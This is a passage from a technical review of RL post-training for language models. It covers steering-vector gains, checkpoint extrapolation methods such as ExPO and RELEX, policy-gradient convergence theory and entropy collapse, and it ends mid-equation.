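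After step 20, the remainder mattered more than the six-dimensional part. In the run shown above, adding only the remainder of the change between steps 20 and 100 to the step-20 model raised accuracy by 3.8 points and shortened responses by a quarter. Adding only the six-dimensional part made responses even longer and did not help the model recover from errors in its working.

Lin and colleagues also created a steering gain on purpose by training the model for 40 steps while holding its movement in the six-dimensional space close to zero. Training changed the model in other directions instead, and accuracy on the development problems still reached 56.5%. Adding the six-dimensional part afterwards raised it to 70.7%, a gain of 14.2 points. So a large steering gain can remain after 40 steps of successful training if something stops the model from moving in that space. Frozen parameters could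 have the same effect, and the training settings would show whether any were frozen.

Rounding can distort the results when repeating this split. The model runs on weights rounded to a 16-bit format, BF16, while training keeps a more precise copy. If the six-dimensional part is subtracted from the precise copy before rounding, many of the small changes disappear but the large subtracted ones survive, which leaves a change in the opposite direction to the part removed. In the runs that held the six dimensions near zero, this mistake lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 45.7% and made the remainder appear to contribute nothing.

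### Why the gain disappeared by step 20

One possible explanation is that different problems stopped calling for the same change. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided 512 problems into eight groups at each checkpoint and estimated the reward gradient $g_i$ separately on each group. The share of the total that different groups have in common is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\left\| \sum_i g_i \right\|^2}.$$

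Noise averages out of the numerator, as it does with gradient estimates from two separate batches. The share would be about zero if the gradients were pure noise and 7/8 if all eight were identical.

At step 10 the share was between 11.1% and 22.0% in the three runs, and by step 20 it had fallen to between 1.5% and 3.6%. The slope of reward along $u_0$ was clearly positive in every run at step 10 but not statistically distinguishable from zero in any run at step 20. The steering gain and the slope shrank together, as the quadratic approximation for weak steering predicts.

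Accuracy kept rising for 80 steps after the share fell, so a low share does not show that training has converged. Noise can hide a weak common signal in a sample of 8,192 responses, and the share would also be low if there were many small improvements that each helped a few problems. In one run the share rose again, to 11.2% at step 30.

A second explanation is the limit on response length. Lin and colleagues cut training responses off at 4,096 tokens. At step 10, between 2.1% and 3.9% of responses hit this limit, depending on the run, and by step 20 between 15.5% and 22.4% did. A response cut off before it reaches an answer cannot earn the reward, so the limit began to penalise longer reasoning just as the steering gain disappeared.

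The steering tests used a limit of 8,192 tokens, and steering still added only about one point at step 20. That suggests longer reasoning would have helped little more, although the model had by then spent 20 steps adapting to the lower limit. Lin and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would require a new run with the higher limit. If the lower limit is responsible, the model stopped moving along $u_0$ because of the training recipe, and more steps of the same recipe would not help.

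### Extrapolating from the run itself

A training run supplies its own candidate for a steering direction, namely the difference between two of its checkpoints. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed the simplest version, which they call ExPO. If $\theta_0$ is a model before training on human preferences and $\theta_1$ the same model afterwards, the extrapolated model is

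$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, every weight moves 30% further in the direction it moved during training. For small $\alpha$, the change in quality $\Omega$ is about $\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$. ExPO therefore tests the slope of quality in the direction of training, and a gain means that quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped.

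Zheng and colleagues tried this on twelve open language models, and all of them scored higher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4, the largest gain was 4.5 percentage points after a correction for response length. They conclude that most such models have not been trained optimally. That is true for quality as AlpacaEval measures it, but the gains don't show that the optimiser failed to maximise its objective. Zheng and colleagues name the KL constraint, which lowers reward by design, as one likely reason for the gains.

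They also varied the amount of training. The method was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Each row here is a separate run from the same starting model, which had a win rate of 8.7%:

| Share of the preference data | Win rate after training | Win rate with ExPO | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 |
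| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |

The gain peaks at 20% of the data, whereas it should fall steadily as the data increase if unfinished training were the only cause. The 20% run also ends up ahead of the full run, even when both use ExPO. Zheng and colleagues suggest that very little data gives an inaccurate direction, while more data teaches the model to rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to write more, since the preferred responses in the dataset averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. In the 40% run, even a small $\alpha$ made responses much longer without a lasting improvement in quality.

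Another experiment used the same 20% of the data but trained for more epochs or with a higher learning rate. The score without extrapolation rose somewhat and the gain from extrapolation shrank, as expected with undertraining. But none of these runs, with or without extrapolation, reached the original run's score with ExPO. More training had reduced the gain partly by making the extrapolation direction worse. So a checkpoint sweep has to test whether the unsteered policy catches up with the earlier steered score, not only whether the gain shrinks.

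### How far ahead a straight line can predict

Extrapolation works best if training moves in a fairly straight line. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether it does in a dozen RLVR settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the run. In every setting, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for the typical weight. The same was true of the log-probabilities the models gave to the tokens in a fixed set of solutions. In an ordinary supervised fine-tuning run, the line explained only 43% for the typical weight.

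They extrapolate in two ways. One predicts the weights at a later step $t'$ from checkpoints at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}.$$

With $t_0 = 0$, this is ExPO with $\alpha = \beta - 1$. The other applies the same formula to the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before they become probabilities:

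$$l_{t'} = l_{t_0} + \alpha\,(l_{t_1} - l_{t_0}).$$

It leaves the weights alone, but both checkpoints have to run side by side.

As the weights are extrapolated further, accuracy rises and then falls. In an extrapolation from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at a predicted step of about 900. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a slight error in the estimated direction, whose effect grows with distance. Accuracy also rises and then falls as steering strength increases, so a decline at large distances is not evidence that training had converged.

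To limit the error, they alternated ordinary training with extrapolation, for example 100 steps of each. They then compared the result with ordinary training for the same number of real training steps. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and one coding test:

| Real training steps | Ordinary training | With extrapolation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.11% | 43.82% | 1.71 |
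| 400 | 43.52% | 45.60% | 2.08 |
| 800 | 44.77% | 46.63% | 1.86 |
| 1,200 | 45.85% | 46.83% | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues label the last row "converged", but a gain of about one point remains. Ordinary training gained 1.08 points between steps 800 and 1,200, so the model was probably still improving slowly, and the extrapolated steps may just have continued that improvement. The evidence is thin, though. The largest difference in that row, 2.9 points on AIME24, is less than one extra problem solved reliably out of 30, and the score on the coding test fell by about a point.

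### Predicting a whole run from its first fifth

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use more of the early run than two checkpoints. Their method, RELEX, treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Record how far the matrix has moved from its starting value $W_0$ after each of the first steps of training.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the one direction $v_1$ that best accounts for all those movements.
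3. Measure how far the matrix had moved along $v_1$ at each step $t$, and fit a straight line $c(t) = at + b$ to those distances.
4. Predict the matrix at a later step $T$ as $W_0 + c(T)\,v_1$.

Wei and colleagues trained three models on MATH for 500 steps, by which point performance had levelled off. RELEX used only the first 15% of the steps for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest:

| Model | MATH, full training | MATH, RELEX | Six-test average, full training | Six-test average, RELEX |
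|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.5% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 85.5% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 88.5% | 87.4% | 47.1% | 46.2% |

With the same share of training, Wang and colleagues' weight extrapolation averaged 28.3%, 40.3% and 43.7% on the six tests, and ExPO averaged 27.2%, 39.8% and 41.7%.

These results show that most of what the run achieved was predictable after 75 or 100 steps. But they give little evidence about whether the model at step 500 was undertrained, because RELEX aims to match that model and roughly does. The model at step 75 was undertrained, but that is already clear from the rest of the run.

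Wei and colleagues also extended the prediction past the end of the run. With the first 125 steps as input, accuracy on MATH was:

| Model | Trained for 500 steps | Predicted, step 500 | Predicted, step 750 | Predicted, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 85.5% | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

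The prediction for the largest model at step 1,000, made from only the first 50 steps, scored 22.7%, far below the model's 73.9% before training. Across all the starting windows they tried, no prediction beyond step 500 beat the fully trained model by more than 0.2 points. That fits their description of the runs as having plateaued, but it is a weak test because the predictions use at most the first quarter of the run, so their errors can grow over hundreds of steps.

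To test properly for undertraining, one would fit a direction to the final stretch of the run, say steps 400 to 500, and move the step-500 model a short way along it. If the training reward rises by more than chance would explain, the run ended while the model could still improve in that direction. ExPO also starts from the final model, but it uses the direction of the whole run. Lin and colleagues steered their step-100 model along directions that mostly control length, so they did not test the thinly spread changes that were producing most of the gain by then.

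### Unfinished training, noise or late collapse

Even a gain from extrapolating past the last checkpoint can come from noise as well as from unfinished training. The random parts of many updates leave the weights scattered around the average path of training. Wang and colleagues found that single gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the long-run direction of training. Larger steps are no substitute for extrapolation because they increase the noise along with the signal. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME24 dropped from 42% to 32%.

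Wei and colleagues credit RELEX's success to noise removal. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, predictions that kept only one direction per matrix reached 71.6% at step 500, against 70.6% with five directions and 70.7% with the raw weights. But when they rebuilt the checkpoints from the main direction alone, without extrapolating, the models performed about as well as the originals, so removing noise seems to help mainly by keeping extrapolation from amplifying it.

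A third possibility is that training had started to harm the model. Wang and colleagues raised the average score from 44.8% to 46.7% by extrapolating the outputs. They suggest that extrapolation continues the earlier improvement while avoiding late problems such as a collapse in the variety of the model's answers. They also saw the weights stop moving in straight lines close to such a collapse. The coding scores are consistent with late damage. The trained model scored 17.9% on the coding test, and extrapolation raised this only to 19.8%, whereas a model given 1,200 steps of ordinary training scored 28.6% in their other comparison. Wang and colleagues don't report which two checkpoints they extrapolated from, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from going past the end of the run or from going back to a point before any damage.

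A few simple comparisons can separate these causes. If an earlier checkpoint scores as well as the extrapolated model, the run had passed its peak. If averaging the last several checkpoints gives the same gain, the cause is probably noise, because averaging does not move the model further forward. If neither matches the extrapolated score but a longer run does, the policy was undertrained. In that case, extrapolation should also raise the training reward, not just the test score.

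### Training the gain into the weights

If steering reveals a change that training could have made, it should be possible to put that change into the weights. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, show that a vector applied during training can leave an improvement that remains at test time without the vector. For each training problem, they took the network's average activations at a middle layer on the reference answer and subtracted those on the model's own answer. During supervised fine-tuning, they pushed the activations toward the reference using either the average of these differences across problems or each problem's own difference.

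On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% after plain fine-tuning, 62.9% with the average vector and 64.1% with separate vectors. Random vectors lowered the score to 54.8%. Across three Qwen models and four datasets, at least one version beat plain fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. On Llama-3.2-3B, separate vectors gained only 0.2 points on average, apparently because the layer that worked well for Qwen did not work well for Llama.

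When Chen and colleagues trained a model with the vector and then added it again at test time, the improvement disappeared. So a model can benefit from a vector in training and get worse when steered with it afterwards, which is another reason not to treat a failure to find a steering gain as proof that training extracted everything. However, the experiment doesn't show that training can absorb an existing steering gain, because adding these vectors at test time didn't help any of the three checkpoints they tried. The vectors also carried information about the reference answers, so the method is partly a different way of teaching.

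Chen and colleagues also used steering vectors in GRPO. They adjusted the advantages of wrong answers with a direction that contrasts correct and incorrect answers. This produces an update even from groups with no correct answer, where the reward gives no learning signal. The improvement carried over to mathematics tests that the model had not trained on.

If a vector produces a gain, a researcher can test whether training would keep it by building the vector into the network as a bias and then continuing to train two copies under the original settings, one with the vector and one without. If the copy without the vector catches up, the policy was undertrained. If the copy with the vector stays ahead, the original policy was probably on a plateau or in a local optimum, and the vector moved it somewhere the optimiser would not have reached in that time. If the copy with the vector falls back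 to the original score, training is undoing the change, which suggests that the test and the training objective differ.

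## How policy-gradient training stalls before the best policy

A policy's reward can stay almost flat for thousands of updates even though changing one bias would raise it a lot. This can happen even without noise in the gradient, because the policy gradient weights each action by how often the policy already takes it.

### Rare actions learn slowly

Take a policy for a single situation, with one parameter $\theta_a$, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

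$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

The expected reward is $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. Raising one logit changes the probability of every action $b$ by

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(b)\left(\mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(a)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r(b)$ and summing over $b$ gives

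$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\left(r(a) - J\right).$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage. An action that the policy takes once in a thousand times therefore gets a very small gradient, however good it is.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the policy takes the better one with probability 0.01. The policy's expected reward is 0.901. A steering vector that raised the better action's logit by 5 would multiply that action's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which would increase its probability to 0.60 and the expected reward to 0.960.

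Training would shift to the better action very slowly. If $p$ is the probability of the better action and $\eta$ the step size, each exact update raises the log-odds by $2\eta \times 0.1 \times p(1-p)$. At a step size of 0.4, the policy needs about 1,350 updates to raise $p$ from 1% to 50%. Nearly half of those updates are needed to raise it from 1% to 2%, which adds only 0.001 to the expected reward.

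| Initial probability of the better action | Updates to reach even odds | Reward without steering | Reward with the logit raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 0.910 | 0.994 |
| 1% | 1,350 | 0.901 | 0.960 |
| 0.1% | 12,700 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| 0.0001% | 12.5 million | 0.900 | 0.900 |

When the better action starts with a probability of 1%, the reward rises by less than 0.0001 over the first 100 updates, so training appears to have converged when it has not. Extrapolating from the slope of reward at zero steering strength also underestimates the gain from steering, giving 0.005 when the actual gain is 0.059. If the better action's probability is one in a million, steering at the same strength gains almost nothing, even though the policy is as far from the best one as it was at 1%.

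### What the convergence theorems promise

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy eventually converges to the best policy. The theorem covers tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every situation. It requires a small step size and some chance of starting in every situation. Under these conditions, training can't get stuck permanently at a bad local optimum, but the theorem doesn't limit how long training may take.

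Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate. For a single situation with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, they showed that the shortfall from the best reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{5}{c_t^2\,t},$$

where $c_t$ is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. This can be very pessimistic. In the two-action example, $c_t$ is 0.01, so the bound guarantees even odds only after a million updates. The dependence on $c_t$ is real, though, because the size of the gradient can shrink in proportion to the best action's probability while the shortfall stays large.

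Mei and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both of their runs, the policy starts by taking the worst action 94% of the time:

| Start | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 1% | 94% | Close to the best policy after 100 updates |
| Bad | 1% | 5% | 94% | More than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best action |

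From the bad start, the expected reward is about 0.15, so both better actions have large advantages. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best one and gets more than four times the gradient, so the policy comes to choose it most of the time. The expected reward rises throughout, toward 0.9, while the best action's advantage shrinks to only 0.1 and its probability falls below its initial 1%.

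A better starting point doesn't always prevent this. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the effect coverage collapse and prove that it can happen even when the initial model gives the best answer at least one time in six. For any small target shortfall $\varepsilon$, they construct a problem with a single prompt in which exact gradient ascent first drives the probability of the best answer down to roughly $e^{-k/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, for a constant $k$, and then needs exponentially many updates to recover. Drawing a few answers from the initial model and keeping the best would solve the same problem.

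A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't help in their construction. To let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the penalty must be weak, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost vanished. What does help is a strong penalty whose reference model the trainers repeatedly replace with the latest policy. If each round of training is exact, the policy after $t$ rounds is

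$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The probability of the best answer can then only rise. The shortfall is at most $\beta \ln C / t$, where $1/C$ is the initial probability of the best answer, so with $\beta = 1$ and $C = 6$, 36 rounds bring the policy within 0.05 of the best reward. Huang and colleagues also prove that inexact rounds need only a polynomial number of updates. That proof assumes a policy with fixed features and a reward that is a linear function of the same features.

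### Long tasks and other update rules

When a task takes many steps, delays can build on each other. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy starts out choosing uniformly, training starts from every situation equally often, and the gradients are exact. Even so, the number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

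$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of situations, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and the discount factor $\gamma$, here above 0.96, sets how much later rewards count. Each main situation in the chain has to wait for earlier ones, and its learning time is at least of the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the situation two places before it. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates become about 32,000 and then 5.6 million.

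Agarwal and colleagues give another example, a chain with a reward only at the far end. In a chain of 600 steps, if the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time at every state, the whole gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$. Such a policy is far from optimal but would look stationary in a numerical test.

One steering vector can have a large effect on a task like this because it acts at every step. If success requires ten correct choices in a row, each with a probability of 25%, the policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising the logit of the correct choice by 1.1 at every step increases each probability to 50% and the success rate to about one in a thousand. A single vector can do this only if it favours the correct choice at every step.

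A plateau also depends on the training algorithm. The natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities, which removes the factor $\pi(a)$ from the softmax update. In the two-action example, it would reach even odds in about 115 updates instead of 1,350 at the same step size. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of situations and actions. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason that PPO, a widely used algorithm related to the natural gradient, works well in practice.

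Another remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, to the objective. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the first update in the two-action example becomes 5.6 times as large, but the policy then settles on choosing the better action only 73% of the time, for a reward of 0.973. Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, whereas without it the shortfall can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$. A steering gain on a policy trained with such a bonus may come just from undoing the bonus's effect, as with a KL penalty.

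### Local optima from shared parameters

Real networks use the same weights in many situations, a case that the theorems for tabular policies don't cover. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, show that sharing even one parameter can make training stall before it reaches the best policy. In their example, the policy is on either the left or the right, and at each step it can stay or move. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1, staying on the right carries none, and moving either way carries a penalty of 2. The policy's only parameter, $\theta$, is the probability of choosing the right side, and it is the same in both situations.

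With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start on the left, the total expected cost works out as

$$10 + 19\theta - 27\theta^2.$$

Always choosing left has a cost of 10, and always choosing right has a cost of 2. Between these two policies, the cost rises to about 13.3 at $\theta = 0.35$ before it falls. If training starts below that point, every small step toward the better policy raises the cost, so the gradient drives $\theta$ to zero. A steering vector strong enough to push $\theta$ well past 0.35 could lower the cost, and ordinary training from there would continue to the best policy. A sweep over steering strengths is meant to detect this barrier on the line between the two policies.

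Bhandari and Russo prove that such traps can't exist under two main conditions, plus some technical ones. First, the policy class must be closed under improvement. If you take any policy in the class and pick the best action in each situation, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards, the result must also be in the class. Second, the problem of choosing those actions must have no bad stationary points of its own. The left-right example fails the first condition, even though its class contains the best policy. For some policies, the best improvement is to stay put on either side, and a single shared probability can't express that.

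Aouali and Sakhi (2026) prove in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* that when actions share features, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with one situation, fixed rewards and logits linear in those features. They study learning from logged data, as in recommendation systems, but the result holds for any objective linear in the action probabilities, including expected reward. They also prove that plateaus can last for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. If only one of a million actions earns a reward of 1 and the policy starts out uniform, exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 stays at least 0.9 below the best reward for about a million updates.

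These examples show that gradient training can fail to reach a better policy even when the same network can represent one. The researchers built them as worst cases, so they don't show how often trained robots or language models get trapped.

### What sampling adds

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled attempts. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, raises the probability of whatever the policy just did in proportion to the raw reward. With one attempt per update in the two-action example, an average of 99 updates out of 100 sample the action that earns 0.9 and make it slightly more likely. The remaining update samples the better action and raises its log-odds by about 0.8. On average, the better action's log-odds rise by 0.0008 per update, but the random variation around that average is about 100 times as large. A long run of updates without the better action makes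 it rarer, so it takes even longer to be sampled again.

Subtracting the average reward stops most of the movement in the wrong direction, but nearly all the learning then happens in the one update in a hundred that includes the better action. Lin and colleagues averaged over more batches when they measured how much gradient different problems share, but averaging can't reveal an action that appears in none of the batches. Steering can reveal it because it changes which actions the policy samples.

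GRPO gives rare successes more weight because it divides by the spread of rewards, which cancels out the small size of the gap between 1.0 and 0.9. With very large groups, the policy in the two-action example would reach even odds in about 25 updates. But with groups of eight, 92% of the groups would contain only the worse action and leave the policy unchanged.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds also give no signal. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts gives no signal is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 1% for $p = 0.5$, 43% for $p = 0.9$ and 92% for $p = 0.99$. A policy that always solves half its training problems and never solves the other half has an average reward of 50% and gets no updates. Its reward curve is flat, and the average doesn't show why, so the share of groups with mixed results is worth recording during training.

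### When entropy collapses

In language models, falling entropy makes these uniform groups more common. According to *STARE* (2026), entropy usually drops quickly in GRPO-style training, attempts at the same problem become alike, and training steps stop being useful. Raising the sampling temperature only delays this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. The policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding its successful attempts makes those tokens even more likely.

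Verma describes an extreme case in which a model was trained with a reward of 1 or 0 to write code edits that it almost never got right. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and it ended up producing about four tokens where it should have written several lines of code. Nearly every group had a reward of zero throughout, so the gradient was close to zero even though the policy was useless.

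Some researchers have treated entropy as a budget that training spends. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives a formula that earlier experiments had fitted to reward $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

When entropy reaches zero, the reward reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. The constants come from fitting a particular set of runs, so this ceiling applies to that kind of training and may not be the best the network could do. The formula also doesn't hold for every run, so low entropy doesn't always mean that a run is nearly finished. Verma's model, for example, had almost no entropy left but hardly any reward.

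Later work also found that entropy and performance don't always move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the correlation between them depends heavily on the task. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) treats the entropy curve as something trainers set in advance, like the learning rate. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that ranking models by entropy didn't give the same order as ranking them by reasoning performance.

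Entropy can fall because the model has stopped making certain errors, stopped padding its answers, or lost some of its ways of reaching a correct solution. Only the last of these suggests premature convergence. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore calls entropy collapse harmful only when the model uses fewer distinct correct solutions and also does worse on pass@k at large $k$ or on unfamiliar problems. By this standard, low entropy combined with a steering gain in average accuracy does not show that exploration ended too soon.

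### Restarting runs that had gone flat

Stronger evidence comes from runs that looked finished and then improved. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents for long research tasks, looked for a sustained drop in entropy together with a plateau in reward. When both appeared, it went back to the last checkpoint before the drop, restored the optimiser's state, and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Reward then climbed to a new plateau, so the policy had converged prematurely, below what the network could reach. Because the fix changed two settings at once, it doesn't show which one mattered.

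*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that training for longer doesn't always work. Extending one run sharply lowered its validation score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. In other cases, improvement levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The researchers then replaced the reference model with the current policy and cleared the optimiser's state, after which training could progress again.

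This fits the theory that Huang and colleagues later developed, but a reset also changes the objective. A policy constrained by a KL penalty may already be at the optimum of the penalised reward, and moving the reference model lets it change further. Improvement after a reset therefore doesn't prove that the optimiser was stuck. Testing this would also require continuing from the same checkpoint with the old reference model and a cleared optimiser.

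Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, restarted a small Qwen model from an apparent plateau and trained it for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy, ignoring answer format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. If the test had 120 problems, which fits these scores, the model went from 36 correct answers to 49, a gain of about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. If the original run had been lowering its learning rate, accuracy may have plateaued because the updates had become too small, which would make this a case of undertraining.

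### Steering during training

If training stalls because the policy never samples better behaviour, steering vectors may be more useful during training than afterwards. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, tested both uses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem and neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Their method changes how the model produces those attempts:

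1. Pair correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, average each attempt's activations at one layer, and subtract.
2. Sort the differences into three clusters and average each cluster to get three steering vectors.
3. For each new problem, make two attempts with each vector and two without steering.
4. Use all eight attempts to update the model's weights, correcting for the fact that steering changed some of the probabilities.
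5. Recompute the vectors from time to time as training goes on.

The final model runs without steering. Zeng and colleagues measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per problem, and then tried adding steering at test time as well:

| Model | Accuracy without steering at test | Accuracy with steering at test | Steering gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.74% | 18.86% | 0.12 |
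| After ordinary GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% | 0.34 |
| After GRPO with steered attempts | 30.34% | 30.85% | 0.51 |

Steering the finished GRPO model raised its average score across six benchmarks by 0.34 points. A two-point change on one benchmark would produce that gain, and reliably solving one more AIME24 problem raises the AIME24 score by more than three points. A researcher with only this result could reasonably conclude that steering had not helped and that training had got most of what it could from the model.

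The last row shows that this conclusion would be wrong. The same network, with the same number of attempts per problem, could reach 4.87 points higher accuracy without steering at test time. Steering the finished model recovered about 7% of that difference. The untrained model had 11.6 points to gain, but steering gave it 0.12, and the largest steering gain was on the best-trained model. The size of a steering gain is therefore a poor measure here of how much a model could still improve.

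### Where the extra accuracy came from

The extra accuracy seems to come partly from variety alone. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training with other kinds of vector:

| Vectors used during training | Accuracy without steering at test |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 25.47% |
| One random vector at a time | 26.65% |
| Three vectors from randomly swapped labels | 27.56% |
| Three random vectors | 27.76% |
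| Three learned vectors, reversed | 27.87% |
| Three learned vectors | 30.34% |

Three random vectors gave almost half the improvement. Reversed vectors, which push from correct attempts toward incorrect ones, did equally well. Neither should help much at test time, but both make the attempts in a group differ from one another. The learned vectors added another 2.5 points, so the direction mattered too.

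A test on a frozen checkpoint of a related model, which handles images as well as text, suggests how this works. Zeng and colleagues gave it 954 training problems and eight attempts at each. Without steering, it solved 54.09% of the problems at least once. Dividing the attempts between the three vectors and no steering raised this to 56.50%, or 23 more problems. Pairs of attempts that used different vectors solved 40.48% of the problems at least once, compared with 38.96% for pairs that used the same vector, even though both kinds of pairs had the same average accuracy, 30.68%.

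Steering can help a model solve new problems without improving its average answer. In GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail gives the model no signal to learn from, and the first correct attempt provides one. The update makes that solution more common, later attempts build on it, and the benefit accumulates over the run. A test of average accuracy after training does not measure this accumulated benefit.

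The experiment is good evidence that ordinary GRPO converged prematurely, because its accuracy largely levelled off in the middle and later stages of training while the accuracy of the model trained with steered attempts stayed higher. But part of the difference may come from weaknesses of this GRPO recipe. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how the advantages and the loss are calculated, reached 27.73% without steering, and adding steered attempts raised that by only 1.34 points. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, steered attempts improved on ordinary GRPO by 1.87 points. The published comparisons don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

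Zeng and colleagues used steered attempts from early in training, so their results don't show whether a finished GRPO model could still catch up. To test that, one could train two copies of its last checkpoint further, one with steered attempts and one without, and then compare them with steering switched off. If only the first copy improved, the finished policy had stalled for lack of exploration, whereas if both improved equally, it was undertrained. A first check that needs no training is to pool attempts made with several different vectors and count how many problems they solve that the same number of unsteered attempts do not. That could reveal missed behaviour even when no single vector raises average accuracy, but it would miss anything that none of the vectors makes likely enough to sample.

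## Check whether the ability was already in the weights

The main argument that a steering gain is a sign of latent capability is that the vector is the same for every input, so anything specific to one input, such as the words on a shop sign, must come from the frozen network.

Researchers have mostly tested the argument by steering models that haven't yet undergone reinforcement learning and measuring how much of the improvement from that training the steering reproduces. If steering reproduces most of the improvement, training mainly brought out abilities the network already had. A steering gain on a finished policy might then come from similar abilities that training left unused.

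### One shift for every image

Meral and colleagues ran the widest test of this kind, on diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. Meral and colleagues took public generators that other teams had already tuned with reinforcement learning, made images with them, and mixed noise back in:

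$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ is the noise level. They then froze the original generator and adjusted only the steering vectors $s$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left\| v_{\text{base}+s}(x_t, t, y) - v_{\text{RL}}(x_t, t, y) \right\|^2,$$

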